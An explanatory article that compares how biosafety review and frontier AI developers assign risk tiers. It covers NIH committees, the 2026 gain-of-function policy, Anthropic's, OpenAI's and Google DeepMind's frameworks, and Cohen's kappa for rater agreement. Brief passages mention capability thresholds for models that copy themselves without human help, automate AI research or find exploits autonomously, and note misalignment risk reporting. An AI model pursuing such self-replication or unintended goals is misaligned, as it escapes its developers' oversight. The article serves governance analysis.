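# Who should assign risk tiers to AI capabilities: evidence from biosafety review

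## What is a risk tier, and what does assigning one involve?

A risk tier is a ranked category that determines which safeguards an experiment or an AI model must have. Biologists have used tiers since the 1970s. Before altering a virus, a laboratory assesses how dangerous the virus is, which helps determine whether the work can be done on an ordinary bench or needs controlled rooms and special ventilation. AI developers adopted the idea in 2023. They test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and apply tighter security and usage limits if it has them.

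Both fields have to choose who assigns the tier, and the candidates are much the same: the scientist or company that wants to do the work, a committee of colleagues, an outside auditor, or a government office. Biology has about 50 years of experience with that choice and AI has about three, so people who design AI rules look to the biologists' record.

Assigning a tier takes three decisions, each of which can be wrong. Someone must decide whether the rules cover the case at all, which tier it falls in, and which safeguards follow.

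Whether work needs biosafety review often depends on things other than how dangerous it is. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes the guidelines under which American universities review work with recombinant DNA (DNA that researchers have joined together from different sources). These guidelines apply mainly to institutions that receive NIH money for such research, so the same experiment can be covered at one laboratory and not at another. A clinical trial that puts new genes into patients needs approval from an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), the local body that reviews biological research, but a doctor who gives the same genes to one patient under a Food and Drug Administration program for individual or emergency use doesn't need that approval. Because the question of coverage comes before the risk assessment, some institutions give it to office staff. The University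 of Minnesota's *Risk Assessment & Biosafety Containment Levels* describes a procedure in which administrators check whether an application needs to go to the committee, and the committee then makes its own assessment of the risk.

### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biologists keep the tier and the safeguards on separate scales, each numbered from 1 to 4. A risk group ranks a biological agent, such as a virus or bacterium, by the harm it can do. A biosafety level (BSL) ranks the practices, equipment and facilities for a piece of work. The risk group definitions below are NIH's, and the descriptions of the first three biosafety levels follow the University of Minnesota's. Labster's *Summary of biosafety level*, a teaching page, gives tuberculosis as an example for level 3 and Ebola for level 4.

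| | Risk group: what the agent can do | Example agent | Biosafety level: how people must work | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No link to disease in healthy adults | Harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* | Standard good practice on an open bench, with a sink for handwashing | Putting new DNA into harmless *E. coli* |
| 2 | Disease that is rarely serious, often with a vaccine or treatment | Dengue virus | Lab coat, gloves and, as a rule, a biosafety cabinet (an enclosed, ventilated workspace) | Handling human blood that may carry an infection |
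| 3 | Serious or lethal disease, possibly with a vaccine or treatment | Yellow fever virus | Controlled entry, ventilation that limits the escape of airborne particles, all handling inside enclosed equipment | Growing the tuberculosis bacterium |
| 4 | Probable serious or lethal disease, usually with no vaccine or treatment | Ebola virus | The strictest containment, typically with full-body suits that have their own air supply | Growing Ebola virus |

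The group definitions combine how sick the agent makes people with whether the illness can be prevented or treated. A good new vaccine could therefore justify moving a virus down a group even though the virus hadn't changed. The definitions also assume a healthy adult, which leaves out pregnant workers and anyone with a weak immune system.

Getting from a risk group to a containment level takes judgment, and NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process." The investigator starts from the agent's risk group, then considers details of the strain and the experiment, including the infectious dose, the route of spread, the quantity, how long the agent survives outside a host, and what any added genes do. A strain more dangerous than its parent may need a higher level, and a strain that has permanently lost its ability to cause disease may qualify for a lower one. The level also depends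 on the procedure. For example, NIH allows researchers to grow dengue virus at level 2 but recommends more containment when they inject it into animals. For most experiments that need advance approval, the investigator proposes a level and the committee has to agree.

WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) distinguishes hazard from risk. A hazard is something that could cause harm, while risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A risk group is close to a statement of hazard, and a biosafety level is a response to risk.

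HIV shows that a pathogen's risk group and containment level can differ. The Government of Canada's *Biosafety Directive for Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV), Human T-lymphotropic Virus (HTLV)* puts HIV in risk group 3 and lists eight other authorities that do the same, including NIH. Yet Canada lets laboratories handle the virus at containment level 2, its equivalent of BSL-2, with some extra operating rules. The reasoning is that many of the expensive features of a level 3 laboratory exist to stop airborne germs, but HIV spreads through sex and blood, dries out quickly, and cannot multiply outside a host. The usual laboratory accident is a needle stick, which ventilation does not prevent.

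American practice divides HIV work more finely, applying three different sets of safeguards to one virus in one risk group, depending on what people do with it. The NIH guidelines of April 2024 call for level 2 for blood samples from infected patients. For growing research quantities of the virus, concentrating it, or doing anything that might produce droplets, they call for a level 2 facility with level 3 practices and containment equipment. For industrial volumes, they call for level 3 throughout. The 2009 edition of the national biosafety manual drew the same lines, in an entry reproduced in the University of Maryland's *Retroviruses, including Human and Simian Immunodeficiency Viruses (HIV and SIV)* (2021). Laboratories unofficially call the middle arrangement "BSL-2+", and Vanderbilt University Medical Center gives some HIV work as an example.

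A group 3 agent does not automatically belong in a level 3 laboratory, though the matching numbers encourage people to think so. WHO's current manual organizes safeguards into core requirements, heightened control measures and maximum containment measures, and a laboratory chooses among them after assessing the particular work. The current US manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, keeps the four levels but also makes assessment of each protocol its core principle. BMBL describes itself as advisory and acknowledges that no single document could list every combination of risk and remedy.

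### Capability thresholds and safeguard levels

AI has a similar pair of concepts. A capability threshold is a described level of AI ability at which stronger safeguards become due. A safeguard level is the set of security and deployment measures attached to a tier. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run capability evaluations, which are tests or studies of what the model can do. Biosafety reviewers can look up most familiar agents in a published list, but there is no such list for new models.

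The pairing of AI risk tiers with biosafety levels goes back to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "modeled loosely" on the US biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic credited the broader idea of such a policy to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous autonomy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and describes the frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

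Anthropic kept the numbered levels, each of which adds measures to those below, and the conditional logic. Later in 2023 it described this logic as an "if-then structure", in which certain precautions have to come first if a model shows certain dangerous abilities. ASL-1 covered systems that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, including Claude 2, which might give some information relevant to bioweapons but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half of a set list of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help.

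Anthropic's AI safety levels differ from biosafety levels in several ways. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, whereas the upper AI levels applied to systems that nobody had built. Anthropic compared this to "building the airplane while flying it" and defined only the next level up, promising to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It also divided safeguards into containment measures, which protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and deployment measures, which govern what users can do with the model. Biosafety levels include only containment, since laboratories do not normally make their pathogens available to the public. Anthropic also promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, so the levels governed whether the company could keep building models as well as how it should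 handle those it had built.

Anthropic meant "ASL-3" to name a set of safety measures, as BSL-3 does, but also used the label for models that needed those measures. In October 2024, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company limited "ASL" to groups of safeguards and made capability thresholds a separate concept. Biologists already drew a similar distinction between risk groups, which classify pathogens, and biosafety levels, which classify containment measures.

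Anthropic has since moved further from the ladder of levels. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level in advance, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." The rewritten policy of February 2026 keeps the ASL labels for protections on existing models. For future capabilities, it replaces fixed lists of controls, which Anthropic had come to find too rigid, with a description of the safety argument a developer should be able to make. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, was the latest version Anthropic listed as of December 2.

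That version shows why the tier and the safeguards need separate decisions. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The next concerns models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. At the first threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security for the weights. At the second, it plans protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use, but it recommends that the industry as a whole go further and adopt defenses that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past. Two people could therefore agree that a model had crossed the second threshold and still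 disagree about which safeguards it needs.

### Wrong tiers and inconsistent tiers

A reviewer can under-classify a case, placing it in a lower tier than its risk warrants, or over-classify it, placing it in a higher one. A scope mistake can have the same effect as under-classification, because a dangerous case left outside the rules gets none of the safeguards they would have required.

Assigning too low a level harms different people than assigning too high a level. When a biologist's work is assigned too low a level, the people at the bench are usually the first in danger, followed by their families and neighbors if the agent spreads easily. Canada's directive reports that laboratory workers or technicians made up 36 of the 200 documented and possible cases of HIV infection at work in US records, though these cases don't show that anyone chose the wrong level, since accidents also happen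 at the right one. Too high a level wastes the researcher's time and money, and it can deprive the public of a test or a treatment. The University of Minnesota has no level 4 laboratory, so work assigned to level 4 could not be done on its campus. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* links matching safeguards to the actual risk with better use of resources and fairer access to laboratory tests and research, which matters most where money for high-containment rooms is scarce.

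A biologist who underrates a virus may well be working next to it, but if an AI developer underrates a model, most of the potential victims are outside the company. Anthropic's first policy concerned disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a developer overrates a model, the company faces delays, extra security work and lost sales, and its filters block requests from legitimate customers such as biologists. A developer that rates its own model therefore bears nearly the full commercial cost of too much caution and only part of the harm from too little. This is a reason to care who does the rating, though it doesn't prove that developers rate their models too low.

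Tier assignments are inconsistent when reviewers give the same case different tiers, which is a separate problem from a tier being wrong. In Canada's directive, all the listed authorities put HIV in group 3, but they disagree on SIV, the related monkey virus. Canada and Germany put it in group 2, while Belgium, Britain, Switzerland and NIH put it in group 3. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in how countries define the groups. If the definitions are the same, some of the authorities are wrong about SIV, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The agreement on HIV doesn't prove that group 3 is correct either, because authorities can read the same literature, consult one another's lists and make the same mistake.

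Consistency is still worth measuring, because it is far easier to observe than correctness. Serious accidents are rare, and the true risk of an experiment or a model is seldom known, but anyone can give two reviewers the same files and compare the answers. Researchers call the result inter-rater agreement. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which the reviewers match. It flatters them when most cases belong in one tier, since two people who barely read the files would often match anyway. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

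kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each sort the same 100 proposals, putting 90 at level 2 and 10 at level 3. They agree on level 2 for 84 proposals and on level 3 for 4, so their observed agreement is 88%. If each had assigned the same numbers of 2s and 3s at random, they would have agreed on level 2 about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and on level 3 about 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

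A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is low here because the reviewers rarely agreed on which proposals needed level 3. For 16 of the proposals, at least one reviewer wanted level 3, but both wanted it for only 4. If each reviewer had split the proposals evenly between the two levels, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. The basic formula also ignores the size of a disagreement, so on a four-level scale a dispute between levels 2 and 3 counts the same as one between levels 1 and 4. Weighted versions of kappa count near misses as partial agreement, which suits ranked tiers better.

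## Who assigns risk tiers in biological research?

In the United States, the scientist who wants to do an experiment proposes its tier, and a committee at the scientist's institution usually decides. The agency that pays for the research can refuse, and a few proposals go on to a national review. Most of these rules are conditions attached to federal money, so a company that takes none can legally ignore them. The main exception is the rule for select agents, a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Anyone who holds them must register with the federal government, regardless of who funds the work. Canada and Britain regulate the work itself by law.

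### One proposal's path through the US system

Suppose a university virologist asks NIH for money to put a surface gene from a newly found bird flu virus into an older laboratory strain, to learn whether existing vaccines would work against the new virus. The project uses recombinant DNA, so it needs ordinary biosafety review. The hybrid might also infect animals that neither parent could, so the project needs a second review, for research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The government rewrote the rules for the second review in July 2026 but has not yet fully put them into effect. The table shows the steps the project would go through once the new rules are fully in effect.

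| Who | What they decide | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Proposes a biosafety level and states in writing whether the work is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research | The IBC on the level; the institution or the funder on the statement |
| Biosafety officer | Advises the investigator, inspects the laboratory and may vote on the IBC | The IBC |
| Institutional biosafety committee (IBC) | Approves or rejects the work and its containment | NIH, if the committee wants to lower containment |
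| Institutional review entity (IRE) | Weighs risks and benefits with the investigator and drafts a plan to limit the risks | The funder |
| Funding agency | Whether to pay; it can also flag a proposal that nobody else flagged | No outside reviewer can make it pay |
| Independent third-party review body (ITPRB) | Recommends whether the work can go ahead without becoming DGOF research | The funder, which makes the final decision |

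An institution must appoint a biosafety officer if it runs biosafety level 3 or 4 laboratories or grows recombinant organisms in large volumes. An officer who thinks a virologist has chosen too low a level can argue for a higher one but cannot veto the choice.

NIH sets the rules for the committee's composition. According to its self-assessment form for committees (NIH, 2014), a committee must have at least five members, who together understand the technology and can judge its risks to public health and the environment. At least two members must have no tie to the institution apart from serving on the committee, and they are meant to represent the surrounding community. These outsiders hold two of the five votes on a committee of the minimum size, but may still hold only two on a committee of 15.

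A committee can require more containment than the investigator proposed. However, according to a comparison of current and proposed rules by NIH (2026), it must get the agency's approval before lowering the containment level for any project. A few experiments also need the NIH director's approval. One example is giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors rely on to treat it, if the microbe isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally.

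The IRE assesses whether the experiment could produce a more dangerous pathogen, or knowledge that someone could use to cause harm, whereas biosafety review mostly covers the risk that the virus could escape or infect someone by accident. The IRE must have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, none of whom may have a conflict of interest in the research under review.

Since 2014, institutions have been allowed to use all or part of their biosafety committee as the IRE. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026) does this but leaves out the community members. The July 2026 policy encourages institutions to include local people on the IRE but doesn't require it. Community members must be present when the biosafety committee discusses precautions such as gloves and ventilation, but they may be absent when the IRE considers whether the work could start a pandemic,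 which is the greater threat to the people they represent.

The funder makes its own check of the risks. *High Risk Research* (2026) describes how NIH does this, in a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. NIH asks the outside scientists who score a proposal to comment on biological hazards and on the plan for handling them, and staff then go through a checklist before any award. NIH officials told GAO that they would not fund a proposal that the local committee or IRE had rejected. Funders also differ in which research they will fund. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which pays for the development of vaccines and treatments, told GAO that it funds no gain-of-function research.

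If the virologist's project might be DGOF research and NIH wants to fund it, the ITPRB, a single national panel, does the final review. The panel should give its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the papers, "to the extent practicable." The funding agency makes the decision, and the policy doesn't specify what happens if the agency disagrees with the panel.

In this review process, it's much easier to raise a tier than to lower one. Almost every reviewer can add safeguards or stop the work, but an investigator who thinks the committee has been too strict has few ways to appeal. The system should therefore be better at correcting tiers that are too low than tiers that are too high, provided somebody notices the mistake. Whether anyone does depends heavily on the early steps, because later reviewers mostly see what earlier ones have flagged.

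National review has been rare. As of July 2025, under the rules that came before the 2026 policy, NIH had referred four projects to its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), for review. The investigators changed or dropped parts of three of them, and the fourth went unfunded. NIH officials told GAO that between late 2017 and mid-2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins on the dual-use list. Universities and NIH's own staff therefore did much of the sorting. The gap doesn't show that NIH referred too few projects, because most of those it supported would not have met the narrower test for departmental review.

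### How the decision came to be local

Scientists began the system of risk tiers themselves. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments until someone had worked out the dangers. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They sorted the estimated risks into minimal, low, moderate and high, and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the risk. They also agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to do with the containment then available.

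NIH turned these ideas into its first guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, barred some experiments and required institutions to set up committees to oversee the rest. They were binding only on recipients of NIH money, who could lose it for breaking them. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for their own grants, and companies could follow them voluntarily. A revision in 1978 gave the local committees more responsibility and required them to include outsiders.

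In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy backed a bill to create a national commission, separate from NIH, to regulate recombinant DNA work in industry as well as universities. Supporters argued, among other things, that NIH was promoting research it was supposed to police. Many scientists lobbied against the bill, and newer experiments suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. Kennedy withdrew his support later that year, and Congress never passed the bill or any of the competing bills.

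So the United States kept the NIH rules as a condition of funding instead of making them law. This let NIH loosen the rules quickly as evidence of safety built up, without going back to Congress. It also left privately funded work outside federal biosafety review, where it remains.

### Dual-use rules from 2012 to 2025

The 1976 guidelines dealt with accidents. Rules on deliberate misuse came much later, after two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams published their studies in 2012. GAO reported that some commentators valued the work because it identified mutations that might let the virus spread among people. The same knowledge could also help someone trying to start an epidemic.

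The government responded by creating a category called dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning legitimate research whose results somebody could readily misuse to cause serious harm. In March 2012, the government told federal agencies to look for such work among the projects they funded. A second policy, in September 2014, made research institutions responsible for finding it and created the IREs. Both policies covered only work that involved at least one of 15 named pathogens and toxins and fell into one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent easier to transmit or resistant to treatment.

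A list like that makes coverage fairly easy to settle, because a researcher can see at once whether a virus is among the 15. But an experiment on any other pathogen gets no dual-use review, however dangerous it is.

Flu and coronavirus research soon needed separate treatment. In the fall of 2014 the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. In 2017 it replaced the pause with departmental review of proposals to create or use enhanced versions of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The four NIH projects went through this review.

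A May 2024 U.S. government policy merged the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen rules and extended them to many more agents than the original 15. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) explained to university grant offices how NIH planned to apply the policy. Institutions had until May 6, 2025, to prepare.

On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement policy. Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would accept no new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. According to a June notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH would also end support for such research by foreign groups in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest until a new policy was in place. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write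 that policy, but it took more than 14 months.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. It forbids federal funding for DGOF research, which it defines by a test in two parts. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

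1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine against it
3. making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or re-creating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

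The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences," such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or heavy losses to agriculture.

The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven kinds of experiment in the 2014 policy. The main change is that they now apply to any biological agent. That brings in pathogens that were not on the earlier list, but somebody now has to judge every proposal, whereas checking the list used to settle most of them. HHS presents the result as a "single, clear standard" in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. But scientists, including some who want tighter regulation, complain of vague wording, according to SEJ's news digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

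In effect there are three tiers. Federal agencies can't fund DGOF research. They can fund "potential" DGOF research, meaning work that could produce one of the outcomes, after the ITPRB has reviewed it. Everything else goes through the usual channels. Research counts as potential DGOF only if relevant experts would expect one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood," so a result that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't qualify. The virologist's hybrid flu virus might belong in any tier, depending on how likely it is to infect new hosts and how much harm it could do if it did.

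Research in the top tier, DGOF, is ineligible for federal money however well it is contained, whereas biosafety level 4 laboratories exist so that people can study Ebola. Even for the middle tier, the plan that the investigator and IRE submit has to change the experiment so that it won't become DGOF research. The ban doesn't cover purely computational work, including software that designs new organisms, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

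Investigators are the first to classify their research. When they apply for federal life-science funding, they must attest in writing whether the proposal is DGOF or potential DGOF research. The institution must then confirm that the investigator answered correctly, and a designated official certifies the application under penalty of law. If funded work later turns out to be possible DGOF research, the investigator must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours.

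The U.S. Government policy also gives the ITPRB a way to find cases that nobody flagged. Each year the panel may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations, the signed statements that a proposal raises no such concern. This improves on the earlier system, in which the department waited for referrals. But the policy sets no minimum, so the panel could audit none. Even at the full 25%, a wrong attestation would have a three-in-four chance of not being audited in a given year.

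The penalties may be meant to make up for that. For a violation, an investigator or institution can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. New awards must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, a phrase from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages. These penalties most obviously target deliberate false attestations, but an investigator can also face the five-year penalty for failing to recognize and report DGOF research that arose unexpectedly.

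These rules give investigators reasons both to declare too much and to declare too little. Someone afraid of losing five years of funding has a reason to declare anything doubtful, and if many do, the panel will have a long queue of harmless projects. But declaring a project brings extra paperwork, a wait of about three months and possibly a ban. Nobody can yet say which incentive is stronger, because the system hasn't processed any cases.

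The panel is to include government officials and specialists in fields from molecular biology to ethics and law enforcement. It must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report each year on its recommendations. Agency heads can ask it for a faster review, finished within 30 days, for public health emergencies and national security needs. Because the federal funding agencies set up the panel and receive its advice, it is less clearly independent of them than of the researcher and the university.

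The panel was due by October 18, 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, set a 120-day deadline for agency guidance, which fell on November 17, though another passage of the policy allows 180 days. By early December, no announcement of the panel or NIH's guidance had appeared. Either could exist without a public notice, but Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, still described the affected research as paused until NIH set its requirements. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their IREs. For now, projects that NIH has flagged as potential DGOF research are waiting for a review process that doesn't appear to be operating.

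The policy's drafters acknowledged that stopping DGOF research without federal funding would take further legislation, a limit that has applied since 1976. An institution that receives federal life-science money must check all its work against the definitions, including projects funded by others, but one that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to do so.

The idea of a separate commission has also returned in the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. A committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025. According to GAO, this bill and its House counterpart would give an independent board the power to approve federal funding for high-risk research. Agencies could therefore not overrule the board, although they can overrule the ITPRB. Like the 2026 policy, though, the board would cover federally funded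 work, so it would be narrower than the commission Kennedy wanted.

### NIH's draft biosafety policy

NIH is also rewriting the 1976 guidelines, and its *Request for Comment* (2026), published on August 19, contains a draft replacement. The current guidelines don't cover work with unmodified pathogens, such as growing ordinary tuberculosis bacteria, although many universities have their committees review it anyway. The draft would cover toxins, natural pathogens that cause human disease, and most genetically modified cells and organisms, but it would no longer cover modified plants. It would apply to all such laboratory research at any institution with NIH funding, whoever paid for the project.

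The draft sorts research by who must approve it:

| Approval needed | Examples |
|---|---|
| NIH and the IBC | New or emerging agents with no recommended containment level; first requests to lower containment for agents in risk groups 3 and 4 |
| The full IBC | Natural agents in risk groups 3 and 4; most genetically modified viruses; requests to lower containment for agents in risk group 2 |
| One IBC member or a small subgroup | Natural agents in risk group 2; modified agents in risk group 1; well-studied cell lines |

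Review by a single member is not allowed today. NIH's guidelines don't currently require anyone to review work with unmodified dengue virus, a group 2 agent. Under the draft, one person could approve it. For some modified organisms, however, the draft would loosen review by replacing the whole committee with one reviewer. That reviewer could still refer difficult cases to the full committee, which would be told of every approval.

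The draft would also reduce NIH's control over containment. NIH now has to approve every reduction in containment, but under the draft its approval would be required only for the first request involving a particular group 3 or 4 agent and for some work with gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population). NIH would publish its decisions, and other committees could rely on them as precedents. This should make tiers more consistent between universities, but it would also spread any mistake NIH made.

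Under the draft, institutions would have to file a written assurance of compliance, and NIH would have to approve it at least every four years. Committees would still need at least five members, including two outsiders. They already have to post minutes online for meetings held since June 2025, and the draft would require them to post incident reports too.

Comments on the draft closed on October 19, and in November Harvard Medical School still listed it as under consideration. The new rules would start six months after NIH publishes a final version, so they can't take effect before about the middle of 2027. The existing guidelines remain in force.

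### Countries with a national regulator

Canada made biosafety a legal requirement with the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009. Since December 2015, anyone working with human pathogens in risk groups 2 to 4, whether at a university or a private company, has generally needed a license from the Public Health Agency of Canada. The Act itself sets out the risk groups and lists examples of the agents in each. The agency can inspect laboratories and suspend or revoke licenses, and breaking the Act can be a crime.

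A Canadian license covers a laboratory's work with a class of pathogens, and officials don't normally approve each experiment. License holders must name a biological safety officer, and research institutions must explain to the regulator how they will find and manage risks in their own projects. Institutions therefore make much of the day-to-day judgment themselves, as they do in the United States. But the Canadian regulator can shut down work it doesn't fund, while NIH relies mainly on the threat of withdrawing funding.

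Britain chose legal regulation soon after Asilomar. In 1976 the government set up a Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, with seats for trade unions and the public as well as scientists, and from 1978 laboratories had a legal duty to notify the authorities before doing genetic manipulation. Under the current regulations, which date from 2014, a laboratory assesses the risk of its work with genetically modified microbes and assigns it to one of four classes, with advice from its own safety committee. It must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, before first using a site for genetic modification, and again for each new class 2 project. Class 3 and class 4 work can't start until the regulator consents in writing. The regulator has 45 days to decide if the site already has consent for work of that kind, and 90 days if it doesn't. Separate rules cover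 natural pathogens.

In Britain, a flu virologist's own laboratory makes the first risk assessment of a class 3 project. An official with no stake in the grant then reads that assessment before the work begins, even if a company is paying for the work.

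## Who assigns risk tiers to AI models?

The company that builds an AI model assigns its risk tier. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employees test the model, others inside the company review the results, and executives or an internal council decide the tier. No American official can change it. The European Union puts the most powerful models in a separate legal category, but lets developers rank a model's dangers within that category.

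A university biologist who proposes a containment level usually has to persuade a committee with at least two outside members. The closest equivalents to those members at the AI companies are independent directors and trustees, who mostly learn of a model's risk tier after executives have set it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's specialists run the capability evaluations, with outside testers where the company thinks it appropriate. Every three to six months they draft a Risk Report, which must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed each capability threshold. Under its current policy, Anthropic sends the draft to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They also receive criticism from colleagues and any comments from outside experts. The two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development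 or release can go ahead. The policy has no rule for settling a disagreement between them.

Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. But both must approve a decision that rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger. This puts the most scrutiny where the temptation to rationalize is probably greatest, though the policy doesn't specify who judges how much a decision rests on that argument.

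Anthropic publishes the Risk Report with sensitive passages removed and has to disclose that each removal exists. At least 200 employees see the full text. Outside reviewers must see it only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded can dramatically speed up AI research, and the removals would also keep a reader from judging the company's conclusions. A model that crossed either of the biological thresholds, but not the one for AI research, wouldn't trigger this review. The Trust can also request a review at any time, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and can publish their disagreements, but they can't block a release.

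Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk that models like Claude are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers didn't intend.

An episode in November 2026 showed how much depends on how Anthropic interprets its own policy. One way to reach the AI research threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The technical report for its newest model, dated the day before, stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single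 model and the other the company's direction. But the rule on outside review applies to models that cross the threshold, so a finding about future models may not trigger it. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes these judgment calls.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's scheme, introduced in April 2025, has two main risk tiers. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it requires adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and it also requires adequate safeguards during development.

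At OpenAI, company staff run the tests. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees from several departments, reviews the evidence and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can then recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a delegate can accept or reject that advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. This gives OpenAI's directors broader written power over individual decisions than Anthropic's policy gives Anthropic's directors.

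OpenAI publishes test results with its major releases and brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them. It has also told the public about a tier decision before a release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, after more testing. The company now believed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

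The Astra decision is evidence that developers do not always rate their own models too low. It is only one case, though, and a high cybersecurity rating also advertises a model's power to customers who want to defend their networks. A high biological rating has less commercial appeal, so a company might be slower to give one.

OpenAI reserved the right to adjust the safeguards a tier requires if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, and promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. Anthropic made a similar retreat in February 2026, when it stopped promising to meet its own industry-wide recommendations regardless of what competitors did. It now promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors are working safely and it has yet to match them. Biosafety has no real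 counterpart to this, since a university can't lower a laboratory's containment level because another university is careless.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its staff run "early warning" evaluations, which are meant to alert the company early enough to prepare before a model reaches a threshold. Staff then draw up a response plan, which internal governance bodies review and approve. The February 2025 edition of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* gave the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council as examples of these bodies.

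If a model has reached a threshold for misuse, one of these bodies must also accept a written safety case before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The framework names nobody who can overrule the governance bodies, although Google's senior management presumably could.

Google DeepMind publishes safety results for its main models. It also aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company itself decides whether its safeguards have left such a risk, so it might not report every model that reaches a threshold.

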